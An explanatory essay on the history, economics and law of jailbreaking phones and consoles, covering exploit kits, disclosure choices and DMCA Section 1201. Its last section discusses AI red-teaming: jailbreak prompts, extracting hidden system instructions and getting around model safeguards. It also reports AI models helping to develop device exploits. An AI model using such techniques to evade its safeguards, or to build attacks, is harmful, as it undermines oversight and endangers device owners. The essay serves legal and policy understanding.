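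Apple aimed the system mainly at companies that sell spyware to governments, whose exploits cost millions of dollars and target a few people. Jailbreakers rely on many of the same flaws, so the system hinders them too. Apple concedes that there is "no such thing as perfect security" and says it wants to make attacks much more expensive to develop and maintain.

In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced that it had bypassed Memory Integrity Enforcement on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. One of its researchers found the flaws on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. The attack was on a Mac, not an iPhone, and it started from an account that could already run programs on the machine. Calif also says that bypassing the new protection took human expertise. Even so, the team needed only six days, and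 Apple's strategy, which depends on exploits being expensive to develop, will be worth less if AI makes them cheap.

### Bans and disabled devices

A device maker that loses control of a device still controls its own servers. *Breaking the console* argues that for PlayStation 4 owners who value online play, losing access to Sony's network outweighs any benefit of running unapproved software. One commenter in the Hacker News thread explains that an Xbox has to prove to Microsoft's servers that it is a genuine console in a secure state. Microsoft can also check whether the console has installed the latest update, and exclude it if it hasn't.

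A ban is much cheaper than a new chip and works on devices people already own. Unlimited access to the hardware also helps the owner less, because the ban is enforced on a server elsewhere. But a ban does nothing to someone who plays copied games alone and offline, and the maker loses whatever the banned customer would have spent online. Makers can also use bans to pressure people who haven't broken anything, as Sony did when it removed Linux from the PlayStation 3.

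Some measures disabled the device itself. In September 2007 Apple warned that many programs for unlocking the iPhone to use other phone networks damaged its software, and that altered phones would probably stop working permanently after the next update. Apple released the update a few days later, and some unlocked phones stopped working. Apple also used to refuse warranty service for jailbroken phones that malfunctioned, according to iDownloadBlog, but owners learned to restore the factory settings before asking for help.

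### The Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, after hackers had beaten the company's console security twice. Tony Chen, who moved to Xbox security in 2011 (Microsoft, *Tony Chen*), explained the design publicly in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019). He said that hackers had modified every earlier console to enable piracy, and that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had ended this pattern by lasting almost six years. This overstated the PlayStation 4's record, since people considered it jailbroken by 2016, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*.

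Chen's threat model, which describes who might attack and what they could do, started with the console's owner as a possible attacker. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's notes on the talk, contrasts this with a PC, whose designer protects a well-meaning owner from outsiders. A console's owner may want free games or an unfair advantage online. Microsoft still earned its money from games, not consoles, so piracy threatened its profits.

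Chen's team assumed that the owner could attach anything to any exposed pin and replace any component with a fake, so data from the hard drive, the flash storage and even the main memory might be false. They trusted the inside of the main chip because its smallest features measured 28 nanometres, and altering them would take equipment that semiconductor manufacturers use. They knew such attacks existed but assumed that people who wanted free games would not spend thousands of dollars on them.

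Microsoft then set a target that an attack should cost more than ten games, or about $600. An attack saves no money if it costs more than the games it would get you.

This target is sensible, but the figure of ten games is open to question. Respondents to Schulz and Wagner's Xbox survey owned about 40 copied games on average. They would not have bought all 40 at full price, so they saved less than the games' total price, but a heavy pirate could still save more than $600. The target also works only if the attack stays expensive for every console. If one person spends a large sum finding a method that everyone else can repeat with a $20 part, the average cost is close to $20. Nor does the target deter people who attack a console because it is difficult.

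Microsoft designed the console around its threat model. A separate security processor inside the main chip held the console's secrets, and no other part of the chip could read them. On the Xbox 360, a hacker who took over the main processor could read important keys. The new console made each key available only during the stage of startup that needed it. Games, system functions and hardware drivers ran in separate compartments whose memory had different encryption keys, so a flaw in one did not expose the others. Restarting the console returned it to a state Microsoft had approved.

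Microsoft could also update almost all of the Xbox One's critical code. The abstract of *Hacking the Xbox One*, a 2026 RE//verse talk by security researcher Markus Gaasedelen, calls every obvious target "disposable". Breaking one version of the software did not let a hacker decrypt or run later ones. Microsoft could not update the boot ROM, so it kept that code very small and added protection against physical interference.

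In March 2026 Gaasedelen showed that he could take control of the boot ROM by disturbing the chip's power supply at precise moments during startup. The attack gives control of everything that runs afterwards, and no update can fix it. He called it a "god mode hardware hack", according to Pure Xbox.

*Breaking the console* mentions earlier public work, from 2024, that exploited part of the system software on the Xbox One and its successor. In the Hacker News thread, someone who had worked on that exploit wrote that it was not a proper hack of the console, because it never reached the host operating system. Other people had nevertheless extracted decrypted games.

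The new break works only on the original 2013 Xbox One, not the later One S or One X. In 2018 slides, Microsoft had already advertised the One X's protection against this type of attack, which suggests the company knew the first model might be vulnerable. To use the break, an owner has to solder a controller to the circuit board and remove some of the board's components. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about one in 10,000 per attempt, using settings found through millions of trial runs.

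TechSpot reports speculation about a modchip that would automate the procedure, and a commenter on Hacker News thought one was possible but might take a while to start the console each time. A cheap modchip would bring the cost of the attack below Chen's target of $600. Attackers would have less to gain than in 2013, though, because Microsoft has moved on to newer consoles and has let owners run homebrew in a developer mode since 2016. TechSpot expects the break to matter most to people who want to preserve the console's software.

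In Steil's table, the first Xbox lasted four months and the Xbox 360 lasted a year. The Xbox One's boot ROM lasted more than twelve years, and by then Microsoft had stopped making the console. One commenter thought Microsoft would have counted even one year as a success. In practice, a "secure" console was one that hackers could not fully break while it was on sale, and that afterwards still took more skill, time and equipment to break than most owners had.

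## How did device hackers decide what to publish, report or sell?

A hacker who had found a way into a phone or console could publish it, keep it for later, report it to the device maker or sell it. In 2007 nearly all the iPhone hackers published what they found, but ten years later the best of them mostly didn't, partly because some buyers would pay a million dollars for a way in.

### Credit for being first

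The hackers who jailbroke the first iPhone posted their methods publicly. According to Vice, a hacker would upload a video to prove they controlled the phone, for example by showing it with an unauthorised ringtone, and then usually post instructions. The first person to find a new way in got the credit.

Open posting also let people build on each other's work. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy had found the flaw behind the first JailbreakMe, and Chris Wade worked out how to exploit it on the iPhone. HD Moore published a detailed analysis, which David Wang used to automate the jailbreak. Relations with Apple were sometimes friendly. Jailbreakers visited Apple's security team at the company's annual developer conference, and one hid a message to particular Apple engineers inside a jailbreak.

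Publishing a flaw also showed Apple what to fix. This mattered little at first because, as Jay Freeman recalled to Vice, a jailbreak kept working for months. By 2017, he said, Apple patched each public jailbreak immediately.

### Saving flaws for later

Faster patches gave hackers a reason to use as few flaws as possible and save the rest. Luca Todesco, a teenage Italian hacker, jailbroke the iPhone 7 within hours of receiving one in September 2016. He was able to work so quickly because he had found most of the flaws he needed in earlier versions of iOS, and Apple had not fixed them. He showed the result on YouTube but kept the method to himself.

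The best-known dispute over whether to publish a flaw or save it came in 2010. The Chronic Dev Team had an exploit for the boot ROM of Apple's newest devices and announced a jailbreak for October 10. On October 9, George Hotz released his own jailbreak, limera1n, which used a different boot ROM flaw. Apple could remove such flaws only from its next chip. One flaw was enough to jailbreak the current phones, so publishing the second would have revealed it to Apple for no benefit. The Chronic Dev Team delayed its release by a few days, rebuilt its tool around Hotz's flaw and saved its own for the next generation of devices. Apple's next chip had neither flaw, so the team gained nothing by waiting.

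Hackers could also publish a jailbreak while hiding how it worked, though not for long. In May 2020 a jailbreak called unc0ver used an unfixed flaw in the latest iOS. Siguza, who wrote the exploit, recounts in *tachy0n* (2025) that Apple had fixed the flaw once and then accidentally reintroduced it. The jailbreak's developer found it by testing whether old flaws still worked. A Google researcher identified the flaw within four hours and told Apple, which released a patch nine days after the jailbreak appeared.

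Siguza withheld the exploit's code at the time because of one technique it contained. A reconstructed version shipped in another jailbreak after 54 days. Siguza wrote in 2025 that nobody had since released a public jailbreak using a flaw still unknown to Apple.

### The Nintendo Switch and coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is security researchers' compromise between publishing a flaw and keeping it secret. The finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after the company has fixed it or an agreed delay has passed. Kate Temkin, a member of the Switch hacking group ReSwitched, tried this with the console's boot ROM flaw in 2018. She reported it to Nvidia, which made the chip, and planned to publish in June.

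The group fail0verflow had found the same flaw as Temkin and set its own 90-day deadline, which ran out in late April. The company Team Xecuter was also preparing to sell a modchip that seemed to rely on the flaw. Temkin objected to people profiting from a secret flaw and encouraging piracy, and she published partly to undercut them. Somebody leaked the details anonymously, and Temkin and fail0verflow both published in April.

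The delay could not protect people who already owned a Switch, but it gave Nvidia time to warn other companies that used the chip, and Nintendo time to prepare corrected hardware. However, someone who finds a flaw can only promise to delay their own disclosure. By the spring of 2018 at least three groups probably had the flaw, and any one of them could end the delay by publishing it.

### Brokers and bounties

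An exploit broker buys exploits from the people who develop them and resells them, mostly to governments that want to get into somebody's phone. Device makers compete with the brokers by paying bounties for private reports. Some of these buyers have announced their top prices:

| Date | Buyer | Top advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium, a broker | $1 million for a remote iPhone jailbreak |
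| August 2016 | Apple | $200,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million for a remote iPhone jailbreak |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million for a remote iPhone jailbreak that needs no action by the owner |
| August 2019 | Apple | $1 million, or $1.5 million for some flaws in test versions |
| June 2020 | Sony | $50,000 and up for a critical PlayStation 4 flaw |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero, a Russian broker | $20 million for a full attack on an iPhone or Android phone |
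| April 2024 | Crowdfense, a broker | $5–7 million for a full attack on an iPhone |
| October 2025 | Apple | $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses |

The brokers' figures are advertised prices, and few outsiders know what brokers actually pay. Still, in autumn 2016 Zerodium was offering more than seven times Apple's maximum award. Apple has since raised that maximum tenfold, which brings it close to some brokers' offers but not to Operation Zero's.

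Vice estimated in 2017 that Todesco's private jailbreak and the flaws behind it might be worth up to $1 million. That may be too high, because the top prices were for attacks that worked remotely, and Todesco had plugged the phone into his computer. But iPhone exploits had become scarce. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security, said in 2016 that a jailbreak now took five to ten separate flaws.

Sony's bounty is much smaller, probably because the main rival buyers are different. A government will pay millions for an exploit that lets it read a journalist's messages, but it has little use for a hacked PlayStation. Anyone selling a console exploit has to find a modchip maker, whose customers may not want to pay more than the price of a few games.

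Once companies pay for secrecy, a finder may no longer be free to publish. Magnet Forensics, which makes tools for extracting data from phones, sued Paradigm Shift in July 2026 over the boot ROM exploit for Apple's A12 and A13 chips. According to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026), Paradigm Shift said it had coordinated publication with Apple. Magnet alleges that the exploit was its trade secret and that an engineer took the knowledge with him when he left Magnet in November 2024.

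*usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reported on July 27 that a judge had ordered the exploit taken offline. By then, people had been able to copy it for several weeks. If Magnet's allegation is true, the company had known about the flaw for at least a year and a half before the phones' owners could learn of it.

The finder's choice therefore came down to something like this:

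| Choice | Credit | Money | How long the flaw stays useful | Legal risk | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | High, especially for the first | Donations | Days or months; for a boot ROM flaw, as long as people use the device | Sony sued Hotz; Apple had sued no jailbreakers by 2017 | Criminals can use it against anyone who hasn't updated |
| Hold | Little, unless the finder shows it off | None yet | Until the maker fixes it, knowingly or not | Low | Owners stay exposed if somebody else finds it |
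| Report | Usually a mention by the maker | A bounty, if the maker pays one | Until owners install the fix | Low, if the finder follows the maker's rules | Least of the four |
| Sell to a broker | None | Potentially the most | As long as the buyers keep it secret | Depends on the buyer and the contract | The buyers' targets, and many others if it spreads |

Money was only part of the reason for the change. In January 2017, Todesco announced that he would stop releasing jailbreaks, and blamed the "idiocy" of a community that bombarded hackers with demands for the next one. By then, a hacker in his position who published a jailbreak gave up a valuable secret and got complaints in return.

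### Did public jailbreaks arm criminals?

A published jailbreak is a working attack on a phone's security, and criminals can download it as easily as hobbyists can. JailbreakMe was especially worrying because it worked through a web page. Dan Guido, a co-founder of Trail of Bits, told Vice that somebody could have turned it into an attack toolkit very quickly, and that "we're lucky that it wasn't".

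Two former Apple employees told Vice that hackers had copied a version of JailbreakMe after Nicholas Allegra, known as Comex, released it. The hackers changed only the last part, so that it launched something they had put together themselves instead of Cydia. One of the former employees called the work "pretty rudimentary".

This account is plausible but poorly documented. Both sources were anonymous, and Vice gave no date or number of victims. In the same article, Vice wrote that there had never been any evidence of malicious hackers reusing a public jailbreak to attack iPhones, and presented this story as a possible exception. Hackers did steal passwords from jailbroken phones, but those victims had removed the protection themselves.

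Siguza's account supports a weaker version of the charge. He writes that before iOS 14, someone who found a new flaw could take the second half of an attack from any of a dozen public exploits. Spyware developers could read those exploits too, so publication probably saved them some work. It is hard to say how much, because the well-funded developers already had their own exploits.

The movement of flaws from spyware into jailbreaking tools is better documented than the reverse. In 2016 researchers found that Pegasus, a commercial spyware product, was being used to attack iPhones. *tfp0 powered by Pegasus* (Siguza, 2016) describes building a jailbreaking tool from the flaws Pegasus had used. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky exposed Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign against iPhones. iDownloadBlog credits that exposure with giving jailbreak developers the one component they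 had been missing for iOS 16.

### Coruna and DarkSword

In February 2025 Google's security researchers captured parts of an iPhone attack that a surveillance company's customer was using. The attack was part of Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits that could take over an iPhone running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 if its owner just opened a web page.

That summer, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), a suspected Russian espionage group planted the kit on hacked Ukrainian websites and used it against selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites. They attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever the visitor lived, and searched the phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. Google could not establish how the kit passed between groups, but suspected a market in "second hand" exploits.

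It is also uncertain who built Coruna. Boris Larin of Kaspersky told The Hacker News (2026) that it was developed from the Operation Triangulation code and continuously maintained. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* quotes a Wired passage in which Rocky Cole of the security firm iVerify says the original programmers appear to have been English speakers, which is consistent with an American origin but doesn't prove it.

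A second kit, DarkSword, worked on newer versions of iOS, from 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used it since at least November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One user was the same suspected Russian group. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all of them by the release of iOS 26.3. Google published its findings on March 18, 2026.

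A few days later, somebody posted a version of DarkSword publicly on GitHub. In Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026), iVerify co-founder Matthias Frielingsdorf warned that anyone could put the files on a server within minutes. Up to a quarter of all iPhones were still running iOS 18. Apple usually expects owners to install the newest system if their phones can run it, so at first it offered no fix to those who had stayed on iOS 18. It released one after the leak, according to Codekeeper's *Apple Breaks Precedent, Patches DarkSword for iOS 18 Users*.

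At least seven or eight independent groups had the leaked kit by August, according to research by the security firm Censys that Antipov (2026) reported in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп*. Censys examined a hundred sites connected with the attacks and found much the same tools on all of them. Nearly half had only a decoy page and no working exploit. The leak therefore seems to have spread one kit widely without producing many new ones. *Fake iPhone Duo Preorders Launch DarkSword Exploit Attempts* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October a fake preorder page for Apple's iPhone Duo was trying DarkSword on visitors who had not updated their phones.

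Jailbreakers reused both the Coruna and DarkSword exploit kits. One developer removed the malware from Coruna and released the rest as a jailbreak, according to Black & White Path's *Coruna Jailbreak Tool Brings PC‑Free Plugin Injection to iOS 13‑17.2.1*. The release notes in NewReleases' *github opa334/Dopamine 2.5b1* list DarkSword's kernel exploit as a new option in Dopamine, one of the main jailbreaks for recent phones.

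A third jailbreak, Relaxin Lite, revived the 2007 method of jailbreaking an iPhone from a web page. Its developers demonstrated it in August 2026, using Coruna's browser exploits. KOCPC reports that during the project an AI tool restored Coruna's support for two Apple chips in three hours. If an AI tool can do that for hobbyists, it can presumably also help criminals keep an old kit working.

So in 2026, attacks mainly spread from the professionals who developed them in secret to spies, then to criminals, and finally to hobbyists. This is the reverse of the route that jailbreakers were accused of opening.

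### What the private market did to public knowledge

Siguza dates the decline of public knowledge to iOS 14, in 2020. Until then, he writes, the public knew almost as much about iPhone security as private researchers did. Apple had mostly responded by fixing individual flaws, but with iOS 14 it began to block the techniques that many exploits shared. A technique that still worked could therefore be worth more than a new flaw. Publishing it would lead Apple to block it, so with few exceptions, people stopped sharing.

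In May 2025 there was no public kernel exploit for iOS 17 or 18, although Apple's security notes kept listing flaws that attackers had already used. The first jailbreak for iOS 26 came 326 days after launch, according to TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch*. Dopamine's developer, Lars Fröder, now works for Cellebrite Labs, which sells phone-extraction tools to police, according to his slides for *State of iOS Jailbreaking in 2025* (Fröder, 2025).

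Some people think owners are safer as a result. iDownloadBlog's writer, a keen jailbreaker, calls Apple's bounties "bribe money" but accepts that more secure devices benefit everyone. High prices also kept most criminals from using iPhone attacks. In CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*, Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future said the attacks had been so expensive that mostly governments used them. Adam Boynton of Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, argued in the same article that the Coruna attack kit showed Apple's defences working, because it avoided phones with the latest iOS and those in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk.

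Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now drew the opposite conclusion. She said activists had warned for years that exploits from an unregulated spyware industry would reach hostile governments and criminals, and that this had now happened. Cole added that a resale market had made once-exclusive exploits available to more buyers. Updating is good advice, but Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that people have many reasons not to update.

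Boynton is right about phones with current software. By the time Google first saw the Coruna kit, it could infect only iPhones that were at least a year behind on updates. But Apple's patches protected the updated phones, and a broker's product loses its value when Apple patches the flaw. Bounty programs and brokers both keep knowledge of flaws from the public, but only bounty programs are meant to get the flaws fixed.

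Publishing a flaw can get it fixed sooner. Apple patched the flaw in the public jailbreak of 2020 in nine days. It did not finish fixing the flaws DarkSword exploited until 2026, although attackers had been using the kit since at least November 2025. Google also found signs that part of the kit was written months before the first attacks Google saw. Still, open publication would not have protected everybody. The GitHub leak was itself a kind of publication, and it put people who update slowly at greater risk.

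Private reporting serves device owners better than open publication or a sale to a broker, but it leaves jailbreakers with little. In October 2026, Calif showed a jailbreak of the iPhone Duo on the day the phone went on sale. According to AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo'da iOS 27.1 jailbreak'ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026), Calif said it would not release a tool, and Apple was already fixing the flaws in iOS 27.2.

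## What did the law allow, and does it cover language models?

In the United States, people can legally jailbreak their own iPhones, but anyone who gives them the tool may be breaking the law. People who want to run homebrew on their own PlayStation have no such permission. Both rules come from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 because digital technology had made it easy to make and share near-perfect copies of films, music and software.

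### Two bans and a review every three years

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that it is generally unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or disabling the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if people normally have to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is the standard example. A phone's operating system is a copyrighted program, so the ban also covers breaking the lock on it, even if the person doing so owns the phone and copies nothing.

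Section 1201 also has separate provisions that ban supplying tools for circumvention, as the law-firm guide *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) notes. Companies can sue under either ban. Deliberately breaking either one for profit is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

Congress worried that the ban on circumvention would block lawful activity, so it allowed temporary exemptions. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, reviews requests and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The Librarian granted two exemptions in 2000, and the Register recommended more than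 two dozen in 2024.

An exemption lapses unless somebody asks to renew it. One exemption let disabled players get past a game's locks to use other controllers or software. Nobody petitioned to renew it in 2023, so the Register did not recommend renewal. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, has won permission to jailbreak TVs and routers. Its *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) describes renewals as work that people often see as "tedious and unglamorous".

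The exemptions cover breaking a lock but not supplying the tool to do it. Hardly any phone owner can find a flaw and write an exploit for it, so most owners can use the exemptions only with a tool that, on a strict reading of the law, nobody may give them.

### From phones to routers

The first relevant exemption, in 2006, let people unlock a phone to use it with another carrier. This gave George Hotz some legal protection when he unlocked his iPhone in 2007, but the exemption did not cover giving other people a tool. Jailbreaking had no exemption yet, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for one in the next review.

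In 2009, Apple argued that jailbreaking infringed its copyright because a jailbroken phone runs an altered copy of Apple's software, which the licence forbids. It also warned of crashes, malicious software, pirated apps and attacks on the mobile network.

In July 2010 the Librarian sided with the owners. The Register had concluded that changing the phone's software to run other lawful programs was fair use, meaning a use of a copyrighted work that needs no permission. A typical jailbreak altered fewer than 50 bytes out of more than 8 million. The Register also thought Apple's objection to unapproved apps had little to do with its interests as a copyright owner. Apple could still try to control what ran on the iPhone, but not by relying on copyright law.

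The later reviews went as follows:

| Year | Newly allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Unlocking phones from a carrier | |
| 2010 | Jailbreaking phones | |
| 2012 | | Jailbreaking tablets and game consoles |
| 2015 | Jailbreaking tablets and smart TVs; good-faith security research | |
| 2018 | Jailbreaking voice assistants | |
| 2021 | Jailbreaking streaming boxes and routers; repairing a console's disc drive | Other console repairs |
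| 2024 | | Testing generative AI; wider access to preserved games |

The exemptions for TVs, voice assistants and routers don't cover jailbreaking to get unauthorised access to copyrighted works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026). Under the exemption, an owner can jailbreak a smart TV to add an app but not to watch pirated films.

### Why consoles stayed locked

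The Copyright Office refused an exemption for consoles in 2012 for three main reasons. A console's lock protects games as well as the console's own software, so breaking it exposes other companies' copyrighted works. The game companies had evidence that people who modified consoles mostly played copied games, and that the same tools were used for both homebrew and piracy. The Office was also not convinced that hobbyists needed consoles, since they could run Linux and their own programs on many other machines.

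The 2005 survey of Xbox owners supports the Office's view on piracy, since even most homebrew writers wanted to play copied games. But phones differ only in degree, because jailbroken iPhones could run copied apps too. The last reason also leaves out the low price that drew Linux users to the first Xbox.

Console owners got two narrow permissions. They can break the lock to repair a disc drive, provided they restore the lock afterwards. Libraries, archives and museums can jailbreak a console when necessary to preserve a game whose maker has shut down its servers. In 2024 the Register refused to widen the preservation exemption, and the Entertainment Software Association, which represents game companies, welcomed the decision. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024) quotes the association's statement that games "present unique copyright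 concerns".

### Whom the companies sued

In January 2011, less than six months after the exemption for phones, Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow in San Francisco over the PlayStation 3. It sued under Section 1201, the federal computer misuse law and several other laws. The judge temporarily barred Hotz from distributing his work and ordered him to hand over computer equipment. Sony also got permission to demand records from internet companies, including records about visitors to his website. In the settlement that April, Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on hacking Sony's products. The court never decided whether publishing a console's signing key was illegal.

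In October 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against three men it called leaders of Team Xecuter, a group that sold modchips and other tools for the Nintendo Switch. One of them, a Canadian named Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to trafficking in circumvention devices. In February 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and another $10 million to settle a civil suit.

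Nintendo has used the same provisions in other civil cases. In 2024 it sued the developers of Yuzu, a program that imitates a Switch on an ordinary computer, arguing that it was a tool for getting around the encryption on Nintendo's games. The developers settled about a week later for $2.4 million and withdrew the program. In 2025 the owner of Modded Hardware, a shop that sold modified consoles and modchips, agreed to pay $2 million.

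Apple left jailbreakers alone but in 2019 sued Corellium, a company that sold virtual iPhones to security researchers. Apple later added a claim that Corellium trafficked in circumvention tools. A judge found in 2020 that Corellium's copying of iOS was fair use, and the companies settled the claim about tools in 2021, shortly before trial.

All of these defendants had supplied something to other people. A company gains little by suing one customer for modifying one console, especially when it can ban the console from its network for almost nothing. Most of the defendants also settled or pleaded guilty, so we learn more from the cases about what a lawsuit costs a hobbyist than about the limits of Section 1201.

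### Laws that opened devices

In 2012 the Librarian decided that the exemption for carrier unlocking would no longer cover phones bought after January 2013. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House in protest. In 2014 Congress passed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which restored the exemption and let owners ask someone else to unlock their phones. Allowing others to help addressed part of the problem about tools, because owners no longer needed to know how to unlock a phone themselves. But the exemption still comes up for renewal every three years.

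The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires some very large technology companies to open their products. Since March 2024, Apple has had to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from other companies' stores. Apple still checks and signs those apps, so code signing remains even though Apple's store has lost its monopoly. The Act is more useful to people who want another store than to people who want to alter the operating system. It has also done little for console owners, because the European Commission did not bring any console under the Act in 2023 or 2024.

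An exemption under Section 1201 removes a legal risk but leaves the lock in place. An iPhone owner in the US who wants another app store therefore still has to wait for somebody to find a flaw, while an owner in the EU can just install it.

### The request to test AI models

In 2023 a petitioner, Jonathan Weiss, asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office received proposals for seven new or wider classes of exemption in that review. Security specialists and academics supported Weiss's proposal and asked for a broader exemption. Speakers for the exemption at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) included Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws; Harley Geiger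 of the Hacking Policy Council, which seeks legal protection for security researchers; and Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT.

The proposed exemption was meant to protect "trustworthiness" research, which covered bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful answers. The existing exemption for security research was written with hackers and software flaws in mind, and it was doubtful whether a racist answer counted as a security flaw. Researchers told the Hacking Policy Council that they feared losing their accounts and being sued.

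Copyright owners objected that the proposal had hardly any limits. The organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that it would cover disc players, and another group of copyright owners said it could cover "any computer under the sun". ACT, another opponent, argued that lawmakers and regulators, rather than the Copyright Office, should set the rules for AI.

The Register at the time, Shira Perlmutter, narrowed the request to generative AI that runs on a company's own servers, such as ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. Almost all the evidence concerned such services. Supporters had found no case where Section 1201 hindered research on open weights. According to one paper they submitted, independent testers favoured Meta's open models because nobody can close the account of a researcher who has downloaded the model.

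Perlmutter thought the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright. She still recommended refusing the exemption, because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change, and because their work probably did not violate Section 1201. The Librarian followed her advice in October 2024.

### Why a model jailbreak is probably not circumvention

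One of the three barriers to research that the supporters had described was the need for an account. Perlmutter accepted that a login system controls access to a work, and that breaking into one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers were logging in with valid accounts and then breaking the terms of service, or opening new accounts after a ban. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even when the user lacks permission or gets the details by deception.

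Another barrier was the rate limit, which caps how many requests a user may send in a given period. Perlmutter did not think a rate limit controls access in the sense of Section 1201, because it makes the user pause but does not require them to supply any information. Some of the supposed circumvention was spacing out requests to stay within the limit, a practice OpenAI's documentation explains.

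The last barrier Perlmutter considered was the model's safeguards, which include filters, refusal training and the hidden instructions a developer adds to a conversation. She concluded that none of them effectively controls access to a work, because a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through in ordinary use. She also noted that safeguards sometimes fail even when nobody is attacking them. In one 2023 study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of the phishing-related content.

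Even if safeguards counted as access controls, she doubted that a jailbreak prompt would count as circumvention, because the system processes it like any other prompt and nobody decrypts, removes or disables anything. She distinguished this from device jailbreaking. She took a similar view of fine-tuning, partly because researchers had shown that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

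It was unclear which copyrighted work a language model jailbreak would give access to. Copyright probably protects the programs around a model, but whether it protects the model itself is unsettled, and customers of an online service may never access the model directly. Jailbreaking a console lets someone run the copyrighted games that its lock protects, whereas getting a chatbot to give a forbidden answer produces new text.

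Oddly, these arguments imply that the law protects a console's lock as an access control because it rejects every unsigned program, but gives a model's safeguards no such protection because they let nearly everything through. That might change as developers rely more on trusted access, which reserves some models for vetted customers. The login for such a model looks much more like a password on a copyrighted program, and someone who broke through it would have a weaker defence than someone who used a prompt to get past a model's safeguards.

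### The evidence that Section 1201 deterred anybody

Supporters had little evidence that fear of Section 1201 had stopped any research. *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests partly because repeated attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. It did not say that the law had worried them. Midjourney banned an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied films and other works. He opened two more accounts, lost those too, and finished the project. Midjourney added a warning about legal action to its terms, but there was no sign that it meant Section 1201.

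Perlmutter also thought an exemption could do harm. If the government formally permitted good-faith testers to use jailbreak prompts, people might conclude that everyone else who used them was breaking Section 1201, when they probably were not. She had "significant reservations" about authorising people to use other companies' servers without permission, since each answer from a model costs its developer money.

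The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register has to consult, disagreed and supported the exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but thought that using a jailbreak prompt to obtain a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention. This is the most plausible exception, since the hidden instructions are an existing text that might have a copyright owner. But the developer protects them with the same kind of training that Perlmutter had found let too much through to count as an access control.

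NTIA also responded to the argument about accounts. It argued that breaking a contract may carry a lighter penalty than violating Section 1201, so a researcher might accept the risk of losing an account but still fear a copyright lawsuit. That is a reasonable description of how people weigh risks, but there was still no example of anyone who had abandoned a project because of that fear.

NTIA then suggested reading the existing exemption for security research broadly enough to cover some AI testing. Perlmutter declined. Nobody had asked her to widen that exemption, and it applies only to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired or has permission to test, which would exclude most of the research in question.

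### A refusal that supporters welcomed

The supporters lost the exemption but got much of what they wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that people who test AI systems by attacking them "have cause to celebrate", because the Office clarified that common techniques do not violate Section 1201. Cohen likewise says in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling reduced the testers' legal risk.

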